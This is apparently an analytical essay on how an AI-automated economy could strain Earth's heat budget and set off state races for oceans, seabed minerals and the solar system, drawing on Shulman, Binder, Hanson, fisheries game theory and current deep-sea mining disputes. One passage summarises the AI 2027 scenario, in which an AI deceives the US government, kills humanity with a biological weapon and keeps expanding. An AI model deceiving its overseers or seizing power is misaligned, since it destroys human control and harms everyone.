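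| Source of electricity | New heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission, one-third efficient | 3 |
| Fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 |
| Panels on bright sand | 1.25 |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Panels on dark ocean | about 0 |

These figures are rough, partly because clouds and air absorb some of the light that the ground reflects. Doubling the panels' efficiency would halve the figures for sand and grassland. Even so, the difference between sand and sea is large enough to matter. The sites where solar power is cheapest are among those where panels would warm the planet most. Floating panels would hardly warm it, though they might do more harm to fisheries.

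Choosing between reactors and panels therefore partly means trading heat against land. Reactors could produce about 680 TW of electricity, nearly 200 times what the world uses now, before their heat reached 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Panels on sand could produce about 1,600 TW within the same limit, but even packed edge to edge they would cover more than three times the area of the Sahara. A state with little land and a strong nuclear industry would thus favour reactors, and more of the harm from its power production would fall on the rest of the world.

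### A tenth of the sunlight

Shulman described an economy that captured 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. At 5%, that would be about a million watts for each person now alive. Shulman calculated that if machines became as efficient as human brains and bodies, each person's share could power AI doing the work of 50,000 brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots.

The division is correct, but Binder's figures for a current AI server imply that computing power comparable to one brain takes about 400 watts. At that rate, a million watts would still give one person the equivalent of 2,500 brains.

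The space required is a greater difficulty. To turn a tenth of the incoming sunlight into electricity, even panels with an efficiency of 45% would need to cover about two-fifths of the Earth's surface. That is more than all the land, so an economy of this size would have to spread across the oceans. If reactors supplied the same power, the electricity alone would add about 34 watts of heat per square metre, almost nine times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Power equal to a tenth of the incoming sunlight is therefore close to a sustainable limit only if it comes from sunlight, and mostly from panels on dark surfaces.

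Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher ceiling of about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today. That would be a third of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, and well over half of what reaches the ground and sea. The figure is reasonable as a physical upper bound, but few people would want to live surrounded by the number of solar panels it would require.

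These figures show what sunlight could support. Based on his judgement about competition and politics, Shulman also predicted that growth would probably continue until natural resources limited it. He expected permissive states such as the United Arab Emirates to become so rich that stricter governments would relax their rules. But he also thought a rich society could decide to leave its oceans empty.

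### A story about robot zones

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes much faster exploitation. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI can build a robot economy without the usual permits. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and they are growing too fast to avoid pollution. The AI then gets permission to expand into areas where people live.

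*AI 2027* explains that its story came from repeatedly asking "what would happen next". The zones are believable, since governments already use such areas to attract factories, and a zone would let leaders permit robots without changing the law for everyone. The speed is much harder to believe. Solar farms like today's on a tenth of the ocean would produce over 100 times the world's present electricity. Reaching that level in two years would require electricity output to double every three or four months from the start, whereas Binder expects the first doubling alone to take about four years. Superintelligent AI might find faster methods, but the scenario assumes this without testing it.

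Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, acknowledges in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect factory construction times and regulation to slow automation. The story is also a poor guide to how governments would treat their land, because the governments in it are no longer really in charge. In the ending with the crowded zones, the AI in *AI 2027* deceives the US government, kills all humans with a biological weapon and continues industrialising. Human officials would have some reason for restraint, because they would have voters or their own health to consider.

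### What a rich economy could repair

Cheap robots and plentiful energy would also make it easier to protect the environment. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025), which examines whether a computer model of economic growth and natural resources can represent the spread of AI, says AI could either speed up or slow the depletion of resources. Robots could sort rubbish item by item, restore old mines and pick plastic out of rivers, which people seldom do now because labour costs too much.

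Recycling would help least when the economy was growing fastest. If output doubles every year and a machine lasts ten years, the machines wearing out now come from a year when factories made only a thousandth as many. Their scrap could supply about 0.1% of the metal for new ones. For panels that lasted only one year, scrap could supply up to half. Once growth stopped, scrap could supply nearly all the metal needed, so an economy that paused its growth would need far fewer mines than one of the same size that kept doubling.

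An economy with far more energy than today's could perhaps clean the air. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from air now use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, removing the 2,000 billion tonnes from the coal-fired build-up would take more than twenty years of humanity's present energy use, but less than three months of the energy use of an economy that used a hundred times as much. The owners would also have to store the gas safely, and cleaning the air would not bring back species that had died out in the meantime.

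Factories and data centres don't need daylight, so a state could put them underground and leave the surface to people and wildlife. It would need somewhere to put the excavated rock, and the heat would still reach the surface. More efficient machines would produce less heat. If each unit of output took a tenth of the energy, an economy that doubled every year would reach the same heat limit just over three years later.

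Governments could also reflect sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. To offset 4 watts per square metre, they would have to reflect a little under 2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Offsetting 34 watts would take about 14%, which would cut the output of farms as well as solar panels. Reflecting sunlight cools the planet unevenly and can shift rainfall, so a state that did it could cause drought in another.

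Moving industry into space would avoid the heat problem. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity for shedding heat. He thinks computing could move first, because data centres in orbit could transmit drug designs and other results to Earth as data. Steel and cement for use on Earth are less suited to production in space, since producers would have to bring them down through the atmosphere. The industries that dig up the most rock might therefore be among the last to move.

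## The seabed and space: resources that no state owns

A state can build solar farms on the open ocean or factories on the Moon without taking anything that anyone owns. Its rivals keep all their land and output, so they have no obvious moment to resist, as they would if it invaded a neighbour's desert and faced an army, sanctions and perhaps nuclear weapons. But the best sites may be taken by the time they arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that one country could come to "utterly dominate" the others this way without using force or making any of them poorer in absolute terms.

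The paper compares this with Russia, which was a modest regional power in the mid-1500s and had expanded its territory fifty-fold by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia still holds most of that land, which supports the claim that a temporary lead can produce lasting territorial gains. But Russia subdued Siberia's inhabitants by force, so it is a poor example of expansion at nobody's expense, and asteroids would be a better one.

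### The sunlight that misses the Earth

Davidson's first argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world relied on growth that keeps accelerating. The second, in the same Forethought paper, is about unclaimed resources, above all the sun's energy. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. If machines could capture all the sun's light, and if raw materials didn't run short, output could rise about a billionfold.

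Humanity's energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after 13 doublings from today's level, and everything the sun gives off after another 31. At one doubling a year, this growth would take 44 years, and for more than two-thirds of that time it would depend on resources that nobody owns today.

Davidson concludes that a state controlling the solar system would control more than 99.9% of all resources and could plausibly extend its control to whatever lies beyond. The arithmetic about sunlight is sound, but the rest is economic reasoning about machines nobody has built. Most of the energy would have to be used in space, because the Earth could not shed the heat. The state would dominate through the computers, factories and weapons it ran there, and would gain much less from cheap electricity at home.

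### A permanent lead or a total one

How much of the solar system a leading state could take depends on how the race works. It might get a share in proportion to its present strength, in which case a United States with 90% of world output would take 90% of the solar system. Rivals might later copy every American machine, but they would have only a tenth of the sunlight to run theirs on, so the American lead would be permanent even though the American share had not grown.

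The race might instead be winner-takes-all, in which case a state with 60% of world output could end up with over 90% of the solar system, a dominance it did not have on Earth. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open.

Suppose two states produce 60% and 40% of world output and send equipment into space in those proportions. Their space industries double at the same pace until all the available sunlight is in use, and nobody fights. If they start together, the larger state ends up with 60% of the sunlight. A head start of one doubling raises its share to 75%, three doublings to 92%, and seven to 99.5%. To get 90%, it would need a head start of about two years and seven months if industry doubled every year, but less than three months if industry doubled every month.

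A short delay would hurt a latecomer much more in space than on Earth, where it could at least fill its own land. It would have no land of its own in space, so the leader could keep taking resources until none were left.

### What would let one state take nearly everything

Rockets would matter most at the beginning. Launching ten times as much equipment as a rival would give a state the same advantage as arriving 3.3 doubling times earlier. The American company SpaceX has carried most of the mass launched into orbit in recent years, so launch capacity is already far more concentrated than world output.

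The advantage would last only if the equipment could copy itself from local materials. If every robot had to come from Earth, industry in space could grow no faster than the supply of rockets, and a rival could catch up by building more of them. Self-copying is also the least certain part of this scenario. The Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, and early factories there would probably import their chips for years, so they would depend on launch sites and suppliers on Earth.

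Some places would also be better than others. A solar collector at Mercury's distance from the sun receives nearly seven times as much light per square metre as one at Earth's distance. Collectors there would also cast shadows outwards, so a state that surrounded the sun with enough of them could dim the light for everybody farther out. This is the clearest way in which a race to be first could become winner-takes-all.

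It is less clear whether a state could hold such a position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that star systems appear to favour defenders, so whoever settled one first might keep it indefinitely. An attacker would have to bring everything across light-years. Rivals within the solar system would be much closer together. Thin collectors in predictable orbits would be easy to find, and a cloud of gravel on a crossing path could wreck them.

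Other states would also have time to anticipate this. Davidson notes that they might refuse to let the leader take everything if they expected it to dominate them afterwards. They could threaten its launch sites or first factories while those were still few and fragile. Davidson replies that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. But such a promise would be hard to believe from a state about to become thousands of times stronger.

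States therefore seem more likely to get shares in proportion to their strength if several of them reach space within one or two doublings of each other. A single state taking everything becomes much more plausible if growth is so fast that a few months' lead amounts to several doublings, because the others would then have little time to build rockets or agree on a threat.

### Racing for the stars

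In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) examined what happens when such a race goes on for a very long time. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He imagined colonists who send "seeds" from star to star. Each seed builds a colony, which gathers resources and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever lands first gets them.

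If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives the trip, it founds ten new colonies and the population grows. Some colonists could then leave sooner or fly faster, even if they lost more seeds on the way. They would pull ahead of the others, and their descendants would take the next stars. This continues until only one seed in 1,000 survives, because the fastest colonists would die out if they went any faster. In Hanson's model, the leading edge therefore moves at the highest speed it can sustain, and each colony there produces one successor on average.

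This can happen in the model even if no colonist wants it, because colonists with other priorities fall behind and find the good sites taken. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use the resources that support rapid growth to launch more seeds, and they never undertake projects with slow returns, such as capturing most of a star's light.

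Great powers would face the same pressure in the solar system. Suppose two states start equal, and one doubles its space industry every year. The other diverts enough resources to its citizens to slow its growth by a tenth. After thirty years the first has doubled thirty times and the second twenty-seven, so the first is eight times as large. If the two states have claimed all the sunlight by then, the second has a ninth of it.

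Hanson's conclusion depends on assumptions that may fail. The model assumes that technology has stopped changing, and Hanson says that later work should consider property rights and coordination among colonies. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the mix of careful and rapacious descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Selection also needs many generations of colonists. A contest between two or three states to fill one solar system would have few, so the states would race only if their governments chose to.

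A patient state could also postpone its other goals, expanding as fast as its rival and using the resources for those goals once nothing was left to claim. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this later use, but these would add almost no weight. The generous state in the example would have done better to wait until then to be generous, though its citizens might not live to enjoy the results.

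*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds less waste because it assumes that probes can cross enormous distances in one trip, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. It also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star system, because the owner could destroy its resources first. If a group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light.

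The formula gives an answer to Davidson's question about a state with 60% of the resources. Suppose two groups have 60 and 40 units of matter, and each sends 24 units of probes to the same stars. The smaller group uses 60% of its matter for probes, which fly at 80% of light speed. The larger group uses only 40% of its matter for probes, which fly at nearly 92% of light speed. The larger group's probes reach every star first, so the smaller group gets nothing. At a star 100 light-years away, they arrive after 109 years, compared with 125 for the smaller group's probes.

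The smaller group's best hope is secrecy. If it sent fewer, faster probes to a few good targets and the larger group noticed, the larger group could do the same and still win. Dust limits speed, since a grain can destroy a probe that hits it fast enough. Once both sides had reached that limit, extra resources would let a side send more probes but not reach targets sooner, and luck would partly decide the race.

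Launching early matters surprisingly little. Over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A group can also arrive sooner by gathering nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years, but could arrive in only 214 if it first collected material from closer stars. Sandberg points out that the stronger group could have claimed those stars too.

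For great powers, control of the solar system would thus be the first concern, because whoever controlled most of it could delay expanding to other stars and still end up controlling them.

### What the law allows in space

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, space and the bodies in it are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. The treaty does not mention mining, and states disagree about how far the ban extends.

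In 2015, the United States Congress gave the country's citizens the right to own and sell whatever they extract from an asteroid or other celestial body, while stating that the country was not claiming the body itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the water.

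The Artemis Accords also hold that extracting resources does not in itself amount to appropriation. The United States and seven other countries signed them in 2020, and more than fifty countries have now signed, though China and Russia have not. The accords are political commitments without the force of a treaty. They allow signatories to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. These zones are supposed to end when the operation does, but a zone around a factory that never stopped working could last indefinitely.

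The fishing comparison would fail in an automated economy. A fishing crew takes its catch and leaves the sea itself intact, but self-copying factories could turn an entire asteroid into machines, so their owner would possess all of it without ever claiming it. Sunlight poses a harder problem, because the owner of a solar collector can use up the light passing through an orbit without owning the orbit.

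A state could also leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. In the 1960s a year was short compared with the time it took to develop a rocket. If economies doubled every year, the departing state's economy would double before its obligations ended, as would every other state's.

### Mining the seabed outside the common system

The Law of the Sea Convention, in force since 1994, treats the surface of the open ocean and its floor differently. States may build installations on the high seas if they claim no sovereignty and respect other users. A floating solar farm could therefore be lawful, though the rule was not written with millions of square kilometres of panels in mind. Minerals on the seabed beyond national waters are "the common heritage of mankind", and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica to mine them. The Authority has about 170 members.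 The United States never ratified the convention and does not belong to the Authority.

On April 24, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to use a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, to speed up permits for American seabed mining, including in international waters. The act is valid domestic law, but its legality under international law is disputed, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The United States has long held that mining is a freedom of the high seas for states that have not agreed otherwise. China called the order a violation of international law.

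The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. Two of its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, which opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether they were still meeting their obligations. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June 2026, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. The following month the tribunal ruled that the inquiry could continue, *Mongabay* reported. The case was the first contentious one that the tribunal's seabed chamber had heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

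Other companies followed The Metals Company's example. By October 2026, companies had applied for or received American rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that is rich in metal-bearing nodules. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported that these areas equalled about half of what the Authority had designated there for mining. Most of the applications were less than eighteen months old, while the Authority had been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the areas overlapped with ones the Authority had already contracted out or was holding in reserve, partly to benefit developing countries, and some overlapped with one another.

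No company had begun mining the seabed commercially. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that American regulators expected to decide on The Metals Company's exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. Conservation groups had sued in September over an earlier step in the process. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the regulators failed to release documents the public had a right to review.

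The United States has also opened its own waters to deep-sea mining exploration. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for 31.5 million acres, an area nearly as large as Greece. That seabed is under American jurisdiction, so the leases do not challenge the Authority. The price suggests that bidders will currently pay little for the chance to look for minerals there.

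The Authority's members responded by unanimously defending its exclusive right to regulate the international seabed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). But they disagreed about what to allow. More than forty governments support a moratorium, while others want commercial mining to start soon, and the July talks ended without a mining code (Hutchins, *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, 2026). The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, argued that a finished code would make the American route "a less attractive option for companies" (quoted in Eco-Business, *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*). A code would give companies a less risky legal way to mine, but her argument also puts pressure on members who think nobody should mine yet.

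The Authority has no ships to stop a miner, but its members could cancel contracts, close their ports or refuse to buy the metal. These measures could hurt The Metals Company because it relies on contractors and facilities in member countries. Its mining ship comes from a contractor based in Switzerland, and it has tested smelting in Japan. An automated economy that built its own ships, smelted its own ore and used the metal at home would be much less vulnerable to such measures.

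The seabed case is modest evidence about what a great power would do in space. The United States is bypassing a seabed system it never joined, whereas to claim the Moon it would have to violate or leave a treaty it has ratified. But a share of the solar system would be worth far more than the seabed's metals, and one president's order was enough to start a rush for claims to those metals.

### Dividing space before anyone can take it

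*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that states agree on rules for space well before anyone can exploit it, so that they would gain more from cooperating than from gambling on domination. It also suggests that clear rules would help even without a world police force, because other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if a grab for resources plainly broke international law.

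States could divide space in several ways. Equal shares per person would favour India and China, while shares based on present output would favour the United States and China. A government that expected to win the race would probably accept only shares based on output, or a rule more generous to itself. An auction could raise money for everybody, but the richest states would buy most of what was sold.

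The enormous amount of energy available in space should make agreement easier. One percent of the sun's output is about 22 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A government that cared only about its citizens' living standards would have little reason to risk a war for the other 99%, but one that feared its rivals would still care how its share compared with theirs.

The seabed convention includes a method for dividing resources whose value is uncertain. A company from a rich country may have to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses which half to reserve. The company has reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which half it will get. States could use the same method for asteroids, as long as the best-informed state still needed the others' permission.

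Rival states could also leave part of space alone. The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that humanity should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's materials. An economy that has used an eighth is three doublings from using everything, so if it doubled every year, the limit would leave three years to stop. Rivals have kept a similar promise not to mine Antarctica, but nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking it.

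Borders in space would be awkward to draw because asteroids and planets keep moving past one another. Quotas for sunlight would be easier to check, since machines in space would have to radiate their waste heat, which telescopes can see. Astronomers have already looked for such heat around other stars. Hanson cites a survey of 230 sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star intercepted less than one percent of its light. Large-scale cheating within the solar system would be far easier to detect.

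Stopping a cheater would be much harder. If two equal states had agreed to pause and one secretly resumed growth, it would be four times as large as the other after two doublings. The other could resume too, but it would never close the gap if it grew at the same pace. Any penalty would have to come within the first doubling or so, probably before diplomats had agreed that a violation had occurred. Factories and launch sites on Earth would be the easiest targets, so the threat would weaken as the cheater's space industry relied less on them.

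Even a united world could not enforce a division of resources beyond the solar system once the probes had left. A message takes over four years to reach the nearest star, and a fleet would take longer. Sandberg warns that major waste could result if states set bad rules, or none, before distant settlements lose contact. The limits would have to be built into the probes, and rivals would have to inspect each other's probes before launch.

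## Why states would race even if all preferred a slower pace

Two great powers could both want to industrialise slowly, to protect their coasts, test their AI systems and give people time to adjust. They might still build as fast as they could, because the best pace for each depends on what the other does. The case for expecting this rests mainly on game theory and expert argument, and partly on history, because no state has yet had an automated economy. How to slow such a race would depend on why the states were racing.

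### Four motives and their remedies

The simplest motive is wealth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that voters would probably demand more growth if they knew it would soon cure diseases that were killing people. A government that wants only wealth doesn't need to own the factories if it can count on a share of what they make. Shulman's example is the Netherlands, which supplies ASML's chipmaking machines while American companies build the leading AI models. He thinks Dutch politicians should ask now for guarantees that their country will share in the benefits.

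A share of foreign profits would not reassure a government that fears a stronger rival. In 1931, for example, Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that their country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. A government with this fear needs evidence that its rival is not preparing to attack, and weapons or allies that would make an attack fail.

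Reassuring a rival would be dangerous if its government wanted to dominate, because that government would treat other states' restraint as an opportunity. Those states would have to be strong enough together to make an attempt at domination hopeless. But an alliance that could deter an ambitious state could also scare a state that was only afraid into building faster. Governments that misjudge a rival's motive could therefore start the race they wanted to prevent.

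A state might also race to claim resources before others do, even if it had no use for them yet. States could remove this motive by agreeing on who gets what while the resources are still out of reach. Shulman suggests treaty assurances that a country leading in AI will not seize the oceans and space. For waste heat, he imagines quotas based on each state's population, its past output or a mixture of the two. A state with a secure quota could leave it unused for decades without losing it. But its neighbours might still fear what it would build once it used the quota.

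### The price of a slower pace

Suppose two states start with equal output. One doubles its output every 20 months, Binder's estimate for an economy that reinvests half of what it produces, and its rival doubles every 12 months. After five years, the slower state has doubled three times, to 8 times its starting output. The rival has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting output, so it produces four times as much as the slower state.

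The ratio of the rival's size to the slower state's doubles every 30 months, so the rival is about a third larger after one year and 74% larger after two. If the slower state then matched its rival's growth rate, the ratio would stop growing but would not shrink, so waiting to see what the rival does would leave the slower state permanently behind.

The faster state's citizens would consume less than their neighbours for only about four years. If Binder's figures scale proportionally, an economy that doubles every 12 months reinvests about five-sixths of its output and consumes the rest. By the end of the fifth year, its people would consume a third more than their neighbours, and their government would have nearly seven times as much output left for factories and weapons as the slower state's.

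A patient government that cared only about consumption would thus choose the faster pace even if it had no rival. It would go slower only for other reasons, such as damage to the environment, the danger of losing control of AI, or unrest at home. Each of the two states would have to weigh these concerns against falling behind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists describe such choices with a table of payoffs. The table below shows a state's payoff for each combination of choices, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The rival faces the same table. Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3, to a race, worth 1. The two versions of the table differ only in the payoff from racing while the rival holds back.

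| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Knowing the rival's plans would not help, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty large enough to bring the 4 below 3.

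The *stag hunt* is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but may each run off after a passing hare. In this game, a state does best by doing what its rival does. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it. A mutual race is also stable, because a state's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it stopped alone.

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on their motives. A government that wants to dominate, or that expects to keep forever whatever it claims first, gains a lot from racing alone, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that acts only from fear is in a stag hunt, because it has no reason to race once it knows that nobody else is racing, and a rushed build-out would still pollute its rivers and leave it with poorly tested machines.

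Shulman thinks rival blocs would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than they would like having their rivals at their mercy. He finds this encouraging because it leaves room for deals that every side prefers to a gamble. But the fear of being helpless also makes restraint fragile. With the payoffs in the table, a state in a stag hunt should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 50%. If being left behind is catastrophic, with a payoff of −8 instead of 0, that chance has to be above 90%, so two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still race even if each were 80% sure that the other would hold back.

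### Why defence looks like attack

States have trouble reaching that level of trust partly because of the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When one state protects itself, it can make others less safe, and they respond by arming, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. In her chapter on it, Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty above all. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

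Kreps argues that AI makes the uncertainty worse because progress in code and private data centres is hard to see, whereas anyone with a satellite can count missile silos. An automated economy would be easier to watch. Solar farms, smelters and ports are hard to conceal, so each state would have a fair idea of how fast its rival was growing. But it couldn't tell what the rival's factories would make next year. A plant that builds delivery drones could switch to armed ones, perhaps within weeks if robots did the retooling. Even with better satellites, then, a state couldn't be sure whether its rival was a threat.

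Kreps concludes that a quick and fairly open race to AGI could be safer than a slow, secretive one because it would shorten the period of guesswork. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testers, who once had months to test some new models, were getting days or weeks.

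Brundage's evidence is about companies selling a product, but it illustrates the stag hunt, since each company promises to be careful if the others are. Kreps's argument is less convincing for industry, because once both sides have automated economies, a state that knows exactly how far behind it is may have a better reason to panic.

### What leaders have said

All four motives appear in official statements from 2025 and 2026, often in the same document. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Justifying dominance on security grounds suggests fear as well as a wish to dominate. The plan also promises an economic boom. Kreps and colleagues point out that it supports open models too, which rivals can download and inspect.

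Officials show their fear of falling behind most clearly when they discuss slowing down. In May 2025 a *New York Times* interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the American armed forces that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

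Plans for the Moon show states' wish to claim resources before their rivals do. In the summer of 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor. He warned that if China and Russia built one first, they might declare a "keep-out zone" around it. Duffy presented the American reactor as a way to avoid exclusion, but a Chinese planner could justify a Chinese reactor the same way.

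China's leaders have used gentler language abroad. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Three months earlier, Xi Jinping had called for self-reliance in AI at home, which a government might do if it expected others to cut off its supplies.

Speeches are weak evidence of what governments want, since leaders choose words to win budgets, votes and allies. None of these statements was about an economy without workers. But they still affect how rivals judge each other's motives. An official in Beijing who reads about unchallenged American dominance has little reason to conclude that Washington is merely afraid, which makes it harder to reach the 90% confidence a frightened state might need.

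### The Great Fish War

States can overuse a shared resource even if none of them fears or envies another. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) showed this with a model of two countries that fish the same waters. Each country chooses its catch based on how many fish there are and how the other will respond.

If a stock of y remains after one season, breeding brings it to y^α by the next, in units where an unfished stock would settle at 1. The growth exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means that a depleted stock recovers faster. The discount factor β measures patience. At β = 0.95, a country gives next season's benefits 95% of the weight it gives this season's. Each country cares only about its own catches, and every doubling of a catch is worth the same to it.

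If the countries manage the fishery together, they leave a fraction αβ of the stock in the sea each season. If they compete, each knows that its rival will take a fraction λ of whatever grows from the fish it spares. Saving fish is therefore worth less, and the fraction left falls to αβ(1 − λ). Each country takes a fraction λ, so the fraction left is also 1 − 2λ. Setting the two expressions equal gives λ = (1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ), and the fraction left is αβ/(2 − αβ). *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) derives the same result by a different method.

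With αβ = 0.9, joint managers leave 90% of the fish, while two rivals leave about 82%. Each rival takes 9.1% of the stock, compared with 5% under joint management. This difference accumulates over time. If α is 0.92 and β is 0.98, joint managers end up with a stock about 30% as large as an unfished one, while rivals end up with 10%. Although the rivals take a larger share of their stock, their yearly catch is nearly 40% smaller. Adding more rivals depletes the stock further. At αβ = 0.9, five rivals leave 64% of the fish and ten leave 47%.

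Competition can also destroy a resource that would otherwise last. Amir and Nannerup model a stock that grows by a constant percentage. With a discount factor of 0.95, joint managers leave 95% of the stock each season and two rivals leave about 90%. If the remaining stock then grows by 8%, it increases slightly each season under joint management and shrinks towards zero under competition.

Amir and Nannerup found that the waste disappears if both countries must fix all their future catches in advance, because each can then save fish without worrying that its rival will respond by catching more. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, also let the countries remember past behavior, so that they could cooperate under the threat that both would resume competing if one cheated. With α at 0.92 and β at 0.98, that threat is enough to keep both countries at the joint level.

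The risk that a fish stock will suddenly collapse can lead countries to fish it out deliberately before it does. Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015) found this in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact* when they added such a risk to the model. They cite a count of 366 fisheries that collapsed between 1950 and 2000, mostly from overfishing. Agreements held among any number of countries if a cheater gained nothing from emptying the sea. Once Walker and colleagues counted the profits a cheater makes while emptying it, agreements held only between two countries, and only if both were patient and the stock grew slowly.

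The model suits resources that several states share, such as the high seas and the planet's capacity to shed heat, better than a desert inside one state's borders. It also leaves out compounding growth, which would make an industrial race harsher. In the model, a country that catches more fish does not get a bigger fleet, so its rival can always punish it by fishing harder. But a state that took more than its share of sunlight could use the energy to build more machines and take still more. After its industry had doubled a few times, a rival's threat to go back to competing might no longer deter it.

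### Regulatory havens

An agreement between the two largest powers would not bind other states. Shulman argues that at least one *regulatory haven* would appear, meaning a jurisdiction that permits industrial building that others forbid or limit. He expects that if the United States refused permits, and so gave up incomes of a million dollars a person, the United Arab Emirates would grant them and raise its own income a hundredfold. The industry would spread from the haven to its trading partners, then to the oceans and space, and stricter governments would come under pressure to permit it too.

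People who doubt this often point to nuclear power, which many rich countries restricted even though it is far safer than coal. Shulman replies that those countries gave up fairly little. France gets much of its electricity from reactors, but it could not make power at a tenth of the cost of fossil fuels and export it worldwide as hydrogen. A few willing countries therefore could not capture most of the technology's benefits. Nor did any state lose the Cold War because it had built too few power stations. Shulman similarly argues that a country that bans genetically modified crops pays a bit more for food but does not weaken its army.

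Shulman offers nuclear weapons as a contrasting case. The great powers all built them because nothing else offered similar power, and many other states relied on an ally's arsenal for protection. He thinks an automated economy would create comparable military pressure and also bring far larger economic gains than nuclear power did.

The comparison explains well why we can learn little about bans on robots from bans on reactors and crops. It is weaker evidence that states can't resist a decisive weapon. Sweden belonged to no alliance, had a serious nuclear weapons programme, and gave it up in the 1960s. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though dozens could have built them. A middle-sized country can rely on a powerful friend or a peaceful region instead of racing, but a great power has no stronger state to protect it.

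Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the investment would move next door. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines. The temptation would never fade, and Binder concludes that someone would give in.

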